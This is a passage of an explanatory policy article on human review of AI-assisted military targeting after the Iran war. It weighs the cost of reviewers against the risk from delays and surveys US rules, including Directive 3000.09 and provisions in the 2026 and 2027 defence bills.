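The figure of 500 targets a day is realistic. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a June 2026 court filing, cited by Just Security, that American forces had used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. Maven can reportedly handle 5,000 a day, and even that would take fewer people than the 2,000 who supposedly did the work in 2003.

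Finding enough reviewers would be harder than paying them. To keep 250 on duty every day, with each working five days a week, a force needs 350. At $200,000 each per year, they would cost $70 million, about 0.006 percent of the military budget that the House of Representatives approved in July (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). But targeting staff are in short supply, as Shanahan described, and reviewers hired after a war begins would have little experience.

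The value of the work depends on how many mistakes it prevents. If 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch 6, each prevented mistake takes about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one person's time. That seems a reasonable amount of work to avoid a strike on an occupied building. If the reviewers also wrongly rejected 2 percent of the valid targets, the force would lose or postpone about 20 good targets a day. Commanders will notice those losses but may never learn about the 6 mistakes the reviewers caught, so they will always have reasons to want less review.

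### Would the delay cost lives?

The main objection to all these rules is that they are too slow against a fast-moving enemy. A mobile missile launcher may be in the open for only ten minutes, so it would escape during a two-hour review. Its next missile might then kill soldiers or civilians whom the strike could have saved, and a count of mistaken strikes would not include those deaths.

Current and former military leaders take the need for speed seriously. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be much greater. Admiral Cooper said that AI tools in the Iran war let leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights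 the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, wants Congress to oversee AI used in planning, but warns that overly strict rules would cause missed opportunities. He expects that restrictions would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

The objection is strong for launchers but weak for most buildings, because fixed sites that planners choose in advance rarely need a quick decision. Thirteen people could have reviewed 1,000 such sites, including the school in Minab, in the four weeks before the attack on Iran without delaying it. A war with China would involve more targets, but planners have had many years to study its bases.

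Moving targets also need a different check. If a drone's camera shows a launcher raising a missile, staff can see what the target is, so an old database entry matters very little, but they still need to know who is nearby. A sensible rule could therefore require a full review for fixed sites and a short check based on live images for moving targets.

Some fixed sites do become urgent, for example when an enemy moves its headquarters into an office building during the war. This gives commanders a way around the rule, because they can call any target urgent. The 50 failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 were all time-sensitive. Commanders should therefore have to record why a target could not wait, and someone else should review a sample of these decisions afterwards. If the share of targets called urgent rose from 10 percent before the rule to 60 percent after it, commanders would probably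 be using the label to avoid the rule.

### What the law requires so far

On 16 September 2026, members of Congress held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In March, Cooper had offered human approval as a reassurance, saying that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

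The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for a hearing, including experts from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. The commission has a Democratic and a Republican co-chair, but it can't pass or amend bills, so the hearing changed no rules by itself.

The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. Software such as Maven, which helps people choose targets, mostly falls outside it. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, for which weapon and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Congress may therefore learn about a waiver for an autonomous drone, but it won't learn from these notices how long officers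 spend on each target in Maven.

The defence bill for 2027 could change this. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212. Section 1524 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development. Clark called this a "big change". But the Pentagon would write the details, and the section sets no minimum time or evidence for a target.

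The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more specific. Commanders would have to be able to supervise, interrupt or stop the use of force, and to understand the situation in which they use a weapon. Staff would train in questioning and overriding AI systems, and the Pentagon would test those systems in realistic conditions. These requirements are useful, but an officer who approves 80 targets an hour could also stop any of those strikes. Understanding the situation is harder, because an officer with 45 seconds per target can hardly do it without relying on other people's work.

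The committee's bill would also create a register of failures in military AI. Just Security observes that most of the proposals focus on technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on a system. Such a register might not include the strike on Minab if Maven worked as Palantir had built it but staff expected it to do more.

In mid-October the full Senate had not yet passed its version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong protections in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On 2 November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, suggested questions for legislators to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the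 protection of civilians. The two chambers usually negotiate a compromise that passes in December or January, so some of these sections may disappear.

Even a law may protect less than it appears to. Congress had required the Pentagon to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the Trump administration could not legally close it without Congress's consent, but Hegseth still cut most of its staff. Staff cuts could also weaken a law that requires a second reviewer, unless the law specifies how many reviewers there must be for a given number of targets.

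International rules are further away. Chatham House, a British research institute, judged in March that a binding agreement on military AI was unlikely in the short term. A United Nations resolution of December 2025 encourages governments to discuss the subject, and the organisers planned three days of informal talks for June 2026. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Its members now have a practical reason to agree on common rules, because an analyst from one country may prepare a target that a pilot from another will strike.
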